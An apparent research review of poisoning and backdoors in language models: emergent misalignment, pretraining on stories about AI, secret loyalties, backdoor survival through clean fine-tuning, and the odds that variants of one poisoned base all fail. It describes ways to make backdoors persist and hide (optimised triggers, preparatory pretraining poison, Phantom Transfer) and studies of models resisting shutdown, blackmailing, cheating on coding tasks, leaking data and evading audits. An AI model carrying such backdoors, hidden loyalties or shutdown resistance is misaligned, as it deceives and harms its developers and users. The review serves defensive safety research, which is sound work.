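Training against bad behaviour can remove it where developers usually test but leave some of it elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in models with emergent misalignment, which gave harmful or hostile answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python text, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is only about 10 answers out of 2,400, but the original GPT-4o gave none. They found the same pattern with another set of conversations and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

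*Natural Emergent Misalignment* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, reports a larger effect. Safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. In both studies, the corrective examples looked like ordinary chats, and their effect carried over only partly to contexts that looked different.

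Dubiński and colleagues found much higher rates of misaligned answers when they mixed the good and bad data, which is closer to how poison reaches a pretraining corpus. With 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time when asked for Python formatting. Without that request, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

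The models learned a trigger that nobody had written into this data, because all the bad examples involved code. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

These experiments used fine-tuning, with far more bad data than an attacker could place in a pretraining corpus, so their rates don't apply to poisoned pretraining. But the experiments are relevant to the exception for training against the payload. Such training may not remove a backdoor if the developer's examples look very different from the contexts where the trigger appears, as when all the safety data is conversation and the trigger is in an agent's files.

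### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

Experiments, including those in this table, have produced conflicting results on how model size affects persistence. Zhang and colleagues list three papers, including *Sleeper Agents*, that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning, and one on poisoned human feedback that found no clear relationship.

| Study | Source of the poison | Model sizes | Planted behaviour | Result as size increases |
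|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.6B to 4B | Attacker's command | Stronger after RLVR: 13.1%, 51.9%, 92.7% (any of 32, ordinary path) |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Several Claude-family models | Insecure code or a hostile phrase | More persistent |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | 65M to 1.3B | Preference for a company | Less retained after SFT: 40% in the smallest, 4% and 14% in the two largest |
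| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | 604M to 7B | Four different attacks | No clear pattern after SFT and DPO, except that prompt repetition needs a larger model |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 3B, 7B, 30B | Command that steals credentials | No pattern after SFT: 8%, 20%, 7% |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 600M to 13B | Gibberish | About equal, measured before any post-training |

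The results disagree partly because they measure different things. The figures from Graf and colleagues show how much of the poison's effect survived SFT, while those from Hu and colleagues show only how strong the backdoor was at the end. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But the larger models may instead have learned the association better in the first place, or become better at reproducing an exact command, which takes more skill than favouring one of two prepared answers.

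The studies also differed in how they set the amount of pretraining text. Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the same amount at every model size, so their smallest models had far more text per parameter than their largest. Graf and colleagues increased the text in proportion to model size, so their larger models were trained on more clean text and, at a given poison rate, more poison. If the ratio of clean text to parameters affects how a model stores the poison, the two designs could produce opposite trends.

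Graf and colleagues report a single learning rate for SFT in their experiment. Developers usually lower the rate as models get bigger, so fine-tuning may have disturbed the larger models more. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which helps an attacker during pretraining, as Souly and colleagues argue, but could also help the developer during SFT. The net effect might depend on how much the clean data overlaps with the planted behaviour.

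The comparison by Zhan and colleagues is the least informative about the effect of model size. Their 30-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer generation than the other two and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Planting the backdoor also cut the share of bugs it could fix from 33.7% to 6.7%. The low survival rate in this model could be due as much to those differences as to its size.

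A fair test would plant the same backdoor in models of several sizes, check that it was equally strong in each, and then apply the same clean training, with a learning rate suited to each model. The largest model in these studies to be poisoned in pretraining and then post-trained had 7 billion parameters, so there is little evidence yet on whether a frontier model would keep more of the poison or less.

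## Planted dispositions and loyalties that need no trigger

A planted preference for one brand, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, needs no trigger but affects only one subject. An attacker might want something broader, such as a model that resists being shut down or quietly serves a foreign government in everything it does. Pretraining text can change how a model answers questions about such conduct, and part of the change outlasts SFT and DPO. There is much less evidence that pretraining text changes what a finished agent does, and nobody seems to have planted a hidden loyalty through pretraining data alone.

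### Pretraining on stories about AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems, from science fiction about murderous robots to technical papers on how models might deceive their developers. A base model learns to predict what a given kind of character would do next. If a prompt says the character is an AI, the model may predict that the character will behave like the AIs in its training text. Researchers call the harmful version of this "self-fulfilling misalignment". A misaligned model acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve.

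*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their text about AI. The researchers trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model's data had the ordinary amount of writing about AI. Another's had very little, because a keyword filter removed about 9% of the documents. For the rest, the researchers added synthetic articles, papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the good option or the bad one. These made up about 1% of the data when they were included throughout training. In other versions, they appeared only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

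The test had 4,174 questions, each with two options. The misaligned option would help an AI pursue almost any goal, such as by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated matching documents, roughly 2,800 per question for each option. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

Every model then went through the same post-training, with two passes over the Olmo 3 SFT data, DPO on about 270,000 pairs, and no RLVR. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on the questions with matching documents, and how much that rate differed from the rate for the model with ordinary web text.

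| Text about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO | Gap before, in points | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | | |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | −13.8 | −4.1 |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | +6.1 | −8.0 |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | +22.5 | +9.7 |
| Misaligned AIs, at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% | +28.8 | +10.8 |
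| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | −35.5 | −21.7 |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | −38.7 | −10.7 |
| Aligned AIs, at the very end | 0.9% | 15.2% | −43.8 | −19.7 |

Post-training shrank the differences without removing them. The two models given text about misaligned AIs late in training kept about 40% of their gap. The models given text about aligned AIs kept between 28% and 61%, and post-training made them slightly to moderately worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data, which mostly covers toxic or dangerous requests from users and has little to do with deception or power-seeking by the model. Post-training therefore seems to have moved all the models towards the middle without specifically correcting the behaviour being tested.

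The late effect also appeared on the textbook questions, where the two models with late misaligned text were still 9 to 10 points worse than the ordinary model after post-training, so they had not simply memorised answers.

However, the size of the effect depends on the prompt. The base models' prompts mentioned that the model was an AI, while the post-trained figures in the table come from prompts that did not. When told it was an AI assistant, the ordinary post-trained model chose the misaligned option 41.0% of the time. Measured this way, SFT and DPO had improved it by less than 4 points, and the late misaligned text made a difference of only about 6 points.

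### When misaligned text produced a better model

One row of the table shows the opposite of what an attacker would want. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option most often of the four main base models, but after post-training it chose that option less often than the ordinary model (26.9% against 34.9%). It was trained on about eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the two models that chose the misaligned option most often after post-training.

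Tice and colleagues suggest, as did an earlier study of toxic text, that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But this does not explain their finding that the model's misalignment rate fell sharply near the start of midtraining, before any post-training, even though the share of misaligned documents had not changed.

The reversal could also be partly chance, because each condition had one training run and the reported error margins cover only differences in how the questions were worded. The reversal holds under all four system prompts and on the textbook questions, but these all test the same model, so they can't show whether a second run would also produce it.

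If the result is real, it makes the attack harder for someone who posts text on the web, because crawled pages normally end up scattered through the corpus, and that arrangement backfired. To get the late effect, the text would have to reach the midtraining data, which developers select more carefully. The dose is also an obstacle, since the late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, around 1,200 times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. A smaller dose might work, because the misalignment rates levelled off early in midtraining, but the experiment did not vary the dose separately.

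The planted tendency was also fairly narrow. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on questionnaires about traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The tendency would be easier to find than a backdoor, unless the model had learned to hide it.

### Whether further fine-tuning brings the old behaviour back

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model to improve a particular skill. If post-training only suppressed what the base model learned, this further fine-tuning might undo the suppression. Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity.

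A trend in an early draft of *Alignment Pretraining* seemed to confirm this, but the researchers now think it was mostly noise. In the draft, the ordinary and misaligned models returned to roughly their rates from before post-training after further training on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. When the researchers repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mixture, 728 million tokens in all, the models generally stayed at their post-training rates.

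A trace of the earlier tendency may still remain after post-training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which a model whose behaviour has been reversed can keep an imprint of its earlier state, which makes the behaviour easy to reverse again. The paper predicts a stronger rebound when the alignment data is narrow. A model could therefore keep its new behaviour while training on Python exercises and still be unusually easy to return to its earlier behaviour with a few bad examples. Tice and colleagues tested only whether the behaviour lasts through the Python exercises.

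### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same idea on a stronger model and with reinforcement learning. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs from *Alignment Pretraining* (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on maths, coding and reasoning, but not safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

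On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the version trained on aligned documents scored best of the three and the version trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions scored much better than the original models.

The pattern disappeared in ordinary chat. OpenAI used seven tests, including one for deception built from real ChatGPT conversations and one that gives the model a strong incentive to commit blackmail. The aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on five of them. The aligned version did better on blackmail, and the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third version on every chat test, which suggests that training on any text about alignment may have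 mattered more than whether the AI in the text behaved well.

The agentic tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on coding tasks that have no honest solution. The direction of the differences between the three versions varied from test to test, and their averages did not differ significantly.

These results suggest that a model can learn to give worse answers to questions about AI scenarios without acting worse when it has tools and a task. They don't contradict the original experiment, which had no agentic tests and no reinforcement learning. It is hard to say how much of the gap between answers and actions is due to the reinforcement learning and how much to the differences between the stories and the tests. In most of the chat tests, alignment improved during reinforcement learning in all three versions.

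OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. That is possible, but Tice and colleagues got results late in training with not much more, and OpenAI's model saw the documents without other text mixed in. Other kinds of text might also work better than fiction and articles about AI. Hu and colleagues' command-line agents acted on plain statements linking a file path to a command, which are much more specific than a story about an AI that lies.

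### Loyalty to a hidden principal

Planted dispositions are most worrying when they benefit someone in particular. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed, deliberately caused orientation to advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal. The principal might be a government, a company or one executive. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) focuses on the extreme case, in which secretly loyal AI systems help their principal seize power.

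The agenda sorts loyalties by how broadly they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. The narrowest are backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed payload. With the broadest, the model looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides how to help its principal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that broad loyalties are much harder to plant, because the attacker supplies a goal and the model has to work out the behaviour. The model needs to know who its principal is and what they want, recognise a good opportunity, and judge whether acting would reveal the loyalty.

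A deployed model has already shown behaviour that resembles loyalty. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far from secretly working for him. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said that the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, a model can begin to favour someone because of facts it has learned, without being rewarded for doing so.

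The closest experiment used fine-tuning. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen2.5 assistants of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of the right kind. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations at every size, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked those views and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

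Training this loyalty took 60,237 conversations. A backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained under matched conditions, reached about 100% in fewer than 1,000 examples. The comparison supports the view that loyalty needs more data than a fixed trigger does, although this loyalty was still narrow and did not require the model to plan.

Many of the conversations taught the model when to refuse. When Lamerton and Roger left these out of the 7-billion-parameter model's training, it gave loyal responses in 19% of conversations about the wrong politician. An attacker working through web pages would find it hard to supply this kind of contrast. That lends some support to *AI Integrity* (2026), which questions whether pretraining poison can instil a sophisticated loyalty at all, because such loyalties may need precise changes in behaviour that are hard to make so indirectly.

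Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that three conditions must all hold before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe. The first is that the principal can train the AI to be loyal, and it is still uncertain whether poisoning pretraining data can do this.

### Pretraining poison as preparation

Some safety researchers accept that doubt but argue that pretraining poison could still be dangerous as preparation for a second attack. On this view, a model that has read about loyal agents may know who the principal is, what the principal wants and how a loyal agent would behave, even though it is not loyal itself. An attacker who later poisons the post-training data would not have to teach any of this. A few vague examples about respecting the principal's priorities might be enough, whereas an unprepared model would need many explicit ones.

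The second batch of poison would then be smaller and harder to notice. In one version of the attack, the pretraining text describes a fictional agent in detail, including its hidden allegiance. The post-training data contains only scattered biographical details that fit the character, each harmless alone, and the model combines them and adopts the whole character. In another version, the pretraining text imitates the format of agent transcripts, so the model learns some of what post-training would normally teach at a stage where developers may look less closely at each document.

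Preparation would pose a considerable danger if it worked, because it is meant to make the training data less conspicuous, which would weaken the check that worked best in the fine-tuning experiment. In that check, a language model read samples of the training data and could pick out poisoned conversations even when they made up only 3.125% of the mixture, though less precisely than at higher fractions. The usual black-box audits of the finished models found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then direct questions exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts.

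Parts of the argument have some support. Lamerton and Roger cite work showing that a backdoor can emerge from fine-tuning examples that are individually benign. The command-line agents are a different kind of evidence, because clean SFT alone made them act on a fact from pretraining, without a second attack. But the behaviour was a single fixed command, and none of this work measured whether pretraining poison makes a later attack easier.

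That central claim is untested. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists it among the open questions about which attacks are feasible, and warns that poison split between pretraining and post-training may look innocuous in each stage. Researchers could test the claim by preparing one base model, leaving another alone, and comparing how much post-training poison each needs and how easily a filter finds it.

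The extra stage may not be worth the trouble, because models already know a lot about prominent governments, companies and politicians, and the attacker has little basic knowledge to add about them. This could also mean that loyalty is easier to plant than it seems, with or without preparation. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* replies that strategic reasoning on an entity's behalf is quite different from favouring it or imitating a known character, and may still take far more data.

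People also disagree about which data gets more scrutiny. The case for preparation assumes that developers check pretraining documents less carefully because there are so many. *AI Integrity* says that post-training datasets are probably vetted and filtered less rigorously. It notes that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker would usually need some kind of access to poison it. An attacker who has that access and faces weak checks could skip the preparation and poison the post-training data heavily. Neither side offers measurements, and practices probably differ between companies.

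Post-training poison may already be easy enough to hide. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a method called Phantom Transfer, in which a model prompted to love the United Kingdom answered general questions. Researchers removed every overt reference to the country from the answers, but fine-tuning on them still made other models, including GPT-4.1, favour the United Kingdom. Neither filtering by a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked nor paraphrasing every example removed the effect. But the method planted only a sentiment. Preparation, if it helps anywhere, probably helps with goals too complicated to pass on this way.

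### How a shared predisposition could differ between variants

A predisposition in the base model might not show up in every variant. Under a hypothesis that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls the persona selection model, post-training draws out one of the characters that the base model has learned. If so, one post-training recipe might draw out a character close to the planted one, while another leaves it unused. A third might suppress it in conversation but not in agentic work, as safety training has done with some other kinds of misbehaviour.

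No experiment here compared two post-training recipes on the same altered base. Tice and colleagues gave every base the same post-training and found a lasting gap in chat models after SFT and DPO. OpenAI used one pipeline for all three versions and found no consistent gap in agents after reinforcement learning. A developer who made one variant of each kind might therefore see the tendency only in the chat model. But the two experiments also used different models and tests, so the recipe may not explain the difference.

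Preparation would divide the variants more sharply. If an attacker prepared the base and then poisoned the SFT data for one recipe, only that variant would become loyal. The others would know the same facts about the principal but behave normally, as would any safety classifiers built on the same base. For a developer who hopes that honest variants will expose a dishonest one, this is better than a backdoor that all of them share, at least at first. But each of the others would need only a little poisoned data to become loyal too. A developer who tested them beforehand would find nothing wrong, because a latent predisposition produces no bad behaviour to measure.

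A single bad fine-tuning dataset can misalign a variant even when its base model is sound. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining.

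## Whether all variants inherit the backdoor, and what that does to diversity

A developer with five variants of a poisoned base would want to know how many carry the backdoor. The best way to find out would be to poison one pretraining run, put the resulting base through several alignment recipes, and test every variant with the trigger. Searches have found no such study. Hu and colleagues put all their poisoned bases through the same SFT, DPO and RLVR. The pretraining run in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) included two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors, one that produces gibberish and one that repeats the prompt, but the researchers tested the model without any safety tuning.

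The available evidence comes from backdoors planted without poisoning the pretraining data, usually by fine-tuning a model that had already been trained. Researchers then use the compromised model as the base and fine-tune it on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would.

### One compromised model, several later uses

The question of whether one poisoned model could compromise everything built on it is older than chat models. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied it in *BadPre* using BERT, a language model that developers adapted to each new task by adding a small output layer and fine-tuning. They continued BERT's training on Wikipedia text in which some sentences contained a rare trigger word. In those sentences, they replaced the word BERT had to predict with a random one, so that the trigger would scramble the model's internal representation of the whole sentence.

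They then fine-tuned the backdoored BERT models on clean data for ten tasks, including judging sentiment, answering questions and picking out names. The trigger lowered performance on all ten, by between 19% and 100% of the clean models' scores. On four of the classification tasks, accuracy fell to about chance, so even a 44% drop could mean that the model could no longer do the task. Without the trigger, most of the models scored within 1% of clean ones.

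In a second version of the attack, Chen and colleagues used antonyms instead of random words, and the backdoor did not carry over to any of the eight tasks they tried. They suggest that the model learned little from the swap because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts. So even in 2021, inheritance depended on what the attacker had planted. The comparison with today's variants is loose, because the attacker ran the training, the payload was only a wrong answer, and the ten models did different jobs.

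In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents on poisoned examples until a trigger made them send private user information to an outside server. They then fine-tuned the agents on clean data, as a developer who had downloaded the compromised model might do. On a customer-service benchmark, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples. On a web-browsing benchmark, it succeeded 100% of the time, even though the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data.

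The attacker had a large advantage in this test. Poison made up half of the fine-tuning examples for customer service and a quarter of those for web browsing. In another experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 2.5% was enough for a 97% success rate, so these backdoors were probably much stronger than they needed to be. Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survive clean training better. Training on the clean customer-service data was also a weak test, because only 70 examples came from the airline tasks used in the evaluation and the rest were general exercises in using tools. Training on the clean web data was a better test because it covered the same kind of tasks as the poisoned data.

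Reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks was no more effective against a model with 5% poison in its fine-tuning data. The attack's success rate was 99.7% before the training and 99.6% after.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, planted a backdoor that faded more. The length of the input triggers it, and the model then reveals its hidden prompt. The model learned this from poisoned examples mixed into a coding dataset. After further fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The fine-tuned model sorted news almost as accurately as one built on a clean base (91.55% against 91.68%), so its developer would have had no reason to suspect that the backdoor still worked.

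### Backdoors built to last

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes P-Trojan, a method for attackers who can do more than supply data. The attacker searches for a trigger whose backdoor gradient matches that of an ordinary task, so that later clean training on the task reinforces the backdoor. The researchers tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using sentiment classification as the ordinary task and a stock refusal as the payload.

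After clean training on sentiment, the optimised backdoor still worked every time in all three models. The success rate of a plain backdoor, planted with poisoned data and a fixed rare trigger, fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in another and from 46% to 0% in the third. The optimised backdoor still worked 99% or 100% of the time after a second round of training on code and maths, as long as the developer mixed in some of the old sentiment data.

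For the largest of the three models, the researchers tried the second round in three ways, which is about as close as anyone has come to testing several recipes on one compromised model. Training on code and maths alone cut the attack's success rate to 67%, but it also lowered accuracy on sentiment from about 94% to 81%. Mixing in old sentiment data kept the attack's success rate at 100%, and so did freezing some of the parameters. Developers use these last two methods to preserve what a model has already learned, and here they preserved the backdoor along with the sentiment skill.

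The difference between planned and unplanned persistence is even sharper in robot-control models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, fine-tuned one such model on several clean datasets and measured which parts changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts most directly involved in movement. The researchers then trained a backdoor into only the stable parts, to make the robot fail at its task whenever a particular household object was in view.

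After clean fine-tuning, the attack's success rate averaged 95.3% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks, and was above 91% in every group. A backdoor from ordinary poisoned data averaged 7.8%. Zhou and colleagues' own backdoor averaged 42.2% when they trained it into the whole model instead of the stable parts, and 10.8% when they trained it into the parts that change most.

On a real robot arm, the attack's success rate was 79.8%, measured as performance lost compared with a clean model. Even without the trigger, the arm completed only about 28% of its tasks, and with the trigger it completed about 5%.

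| Study | How the attacker planted the backdoor | Later clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Altered text, in training the attacker ran | Ten language tasks | Performance fell on all ten |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Data alone, 25% or 50% poison | Web browsing; tool use | 100%; above 90% |
| Wen and colleagues | Data alone | News classification | About 40% |
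| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* | Data alone | Sentiment | 70%, 4% and 0% in three models |
| The same | Optimised trigger | Sentiment, then code and maths | 67% to 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Data alone | Simulated robot tasks | 7.8% |
| The same | Training confined to stable parts | Simulated and real robot tasks | 79.8% to 95.3% |

Backdoors designed to persist mostly did, while those planted through data alone ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint could use the methods that make backdoors persist. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web can't, because they don't control which weights store the behaviour and have no access to the gradients of a model that doesn't exist yet. The robot result is therefore weak evidence about web poisoning, even though it is the most striking figure in the table.

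Web poison has one advantage, that it enters during pretraining. The gibberish backdoor survived SFT and DPO, and the file-path backdoor survived SFT, DPO and RLVR, both without any special engineering. But each result comes from a single post-training recipe or from successive stages of one.

### The chance that every variant fails together

Let c be the chance that the base is poisoned, and s the chance that the backdoor survives one recipe. Assume for now that, once the base is poisoned, each recipe keeps or removes the backdoor independently of the others. The chance that all n variants are compromised is then

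P(all n, one shared base) = c × sⁿ

If each variant instead had its own base, and each base was poisoned or clean independently of the rest, the chance would be

P(all n, separate bases) = (c × s)ⁿ

If c = 1% and s = 0.9, the chance that all five variants built on a shared base are compromised is 0.01 × 0.9⁵, or 0.59%. With five independent bases, it is 0.009⁵, or about 6 in 100 billion. The shared base therefore makes it 100 million times as likely that all five are compromised. That ratio is 1/c⁴, so it does not depend on s.

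These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has a good estimate of c for a frontier model, and real base models are not fully independent, since developers collect much of their data from the same web. The calculation still helps show which quantities matter.

Total failure is also too narrow a standard, because many systems would fail sooner. In a system that acts on a majority vote, an attacker needs only three variants of the five. The chance of at least three, given a poisoned base, is

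10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵

which comes to 0.991 for s = 0.9, 0.5 for s = 0.5 and 0.0086 for s = 0.1. The table multiplies these by c = 1% and adds the other cases.

| Survival chance s | Bases | At least one compromised | At least three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | One shared | 1.0% | 0.99% | 0.59% |
| 0.9 | Five independent | 4.4% | 7 in a million | 6 in 100 billion |
| 0.5 | One shared | 0.97% | 0.50% | 0.03% |
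| 0.5 | Five independent | 2.5% | 1 in a million | 3 in a trillion |
| 0.1 | One shared | 0.41% | 0.0086% | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | Five independent | 0.50% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a quadrillion |

A single model from this base would be compromised with probability c × s, which is 0.9% for s = 0.9, slightly lower than the 0.99% for a majority of five. Voting therefore slightly raises the risk when most recipes keep the backdoor, because the compromised variants outvote the occasional one that lost it. At s = 0.5 the vote makes no difference. At s = 0.1 it cuts the risk about twelvefold, from 0.1% to 0.0086%. Requiring all five variants to agree is safer than voting at every value of s, but for s = 0.9 it only reduces the risk from 0.9% to 0.59%.

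However, independent bases make it more likely that at least one variant is compromised. Five bases give the attacker five chances to succeed, so at s = 0.9 the probability rises from 1.0% with a shared base to 4.4%. A developer who fears that one compromised model could cause a disaster on its own would therefore be better off with a shared base.

### Why survival is probably correlated across recipes

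Assuming that the recipes are independent favors the developer, because it treats s as a fixed number. The experiments suggest that s depends heavily on the backdoor, and every variant of a base has the same backdoor. A durable backdoor will probably survive all five recipes, while a fragile one may survive none.

Write S for the survival chance of whichever backdoor the attacker happened to plant. The chance of total failure is then

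c × E[Sⁿ]

where E means the average over backdoors. This is always at least as large as c × (E[S])ⁿ, the figure that comes from using the average survival chance, and the gap can be enormous. Suppose that one backdoor in ten survives every recipe and the other nine survive none. The average is 0.1, as in the bottom rows of the table. But the chance that all five variants are compromised is now 0.1%, where the table has 1 in 10 million. The chance of a compromised majority is also 0.1%, about twelve times the table's figure.

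There is decent evidence that S varies this much. Under identical clean training, a robot backdoor kept 95.3% or 10.8% of its effect, depending on which parts of the model held it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), one participant in a shared training run secretly alters the model. Safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had added it all at once, but when the attacker had added it gradually, it still worked more than 60% of the time.

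Recipes also tend to resemble one another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean PPO, a reinforcement-learning method often used with human feedback, suppressed the SFT backdoor in every model tested, just as clean DPO did. The two methods work quite differently, but they used the same preference data, which favours harmless replies. The payload was compliance with harmful requests, so both methods trained directly against it. They therefore didn't count as two independent recipes, although the shared outcome was good in this case.

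A shared training stage could easily leave every variant with the backdoor. Suppose a developer writes five constitutions but uses one large SFT dataset before the recipes diverge. If a backdoor survives the SFT, all five variants start with it, and only later training can remove it. None of the constitutions is likely to mention the trigger. The mixed-deployment proposals favour late differences because they are cheap, and this risk is a drawback of that choice.

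Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a more general version of this point. They start from defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, this would happen 10% of the time, and nine of the ten safeguards would add nothing.

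Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as models that pretend to be aligned from early in training. The same five conditions threaten reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version of it that uses feedback from an AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap largely to the pipeline these techniques share, in which a model is pretrained and then aligned. Techniques that work differently, such as adjusting a model's internal representations directly, have a different set of weaknesses.

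The analysis is theoretical and, by its own description, exploratory. It also considers techniques applied together to one model, while a developer with variants would apply different techniques to different models. Its seven conditions do not include a poisoned base model, though it cites *Sleeper Agents* as a case where standard techniques together failed to remove a backdoor. Still, it supports treating five recipes from the same pipeline as considerably fewer than five independent safeguards.

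The P-Trojan results offer a little evidence on the other side. Continuing to train one compromised model in three different ways left the backdoor at 67%, 100% and 100%, so the training recipe makes some difference even to a backdoor designed to survive. But all three figures are high, and a developer would have had to accept a worse model to get the lowest.

### When one bad base defeats the strategy

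The strong claim is that a single compromised base model defeats any diversity strategy that relies only on varied post-training. This is true only if the backdoor survives in nearly every variant, and the trigger reaches the variants meant to act as a check and makes them fail in a way that helps the attacker.

The trigger will often reach more than one variant, because a variant that reviews another's work usually reads the same files and messages. The file path that Hu and colleagues used could appear in a user's own request, which every variant working on that request would read. A length trigger is even harder to keep out, because nobody has to type anything unusual to set it off. In a simulation by Wen and colleagues, a backdoored model tried to send out the conversation history in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and leaked it correctly in 75% of those over 700, though only 32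 conversations were that long. A reviewer that reads the whole conversation has an input at least as long as the agent's.

Variants that serve different users are less exposed. A customer-service variant may never receive a file path, so its backdoor could stay dormant throughout its use. This limits the damage at any one moment, but it doesn't provide a check on the variants that do receive one.

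It is less clear that the reviewer's failure would help the attacker, who needs the reviewer to approve the agent's action. Suppose the payload is a fixed command, which the agent issues when it sees the trigger. A reviewer with the same backdoor sees the trigger too, but if it writes out the command or produces gibberish instead of a verdict, the system has no valid approval. A careful developer would have set the system to stop in that case.

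Poison that states the rule in plain text might achieve this without further effort, if a reviewer model built on the same base model has also learned the planted rule and treats the command as routine. No one has tested whether backdoored variants approve one another's triggered actions. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since it needs no new pretraining run.

Because a backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger, a developer could also show the reviewer only the proposed command and none of the surrounding text. The reviewer might then judge the command properly even if it has inherited the backdoor. However, the reviewer would lack the context that often decides whether a command is harmful, and the approach would not work if the trigger were part of the command.

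A variant that inherits a backdoor does not necessarily act on it every time. In the strongest agent from the pretraining experiments, the attacker's command appeared in about 51% of single responses. If five variants each had that rate and their responses to a given request were independent, at least three would produce the command about 52% of the time, and all five would do so only about 3% of the time. An unreliable backdoor that reaches every variant can therefore still determine the result of a majority vote, but it will usually fail to produce a unanimous one. The responses would probably not be independent, though, because some requests produce the payload much more often than others, and these may well be the same requests across variants of one base.

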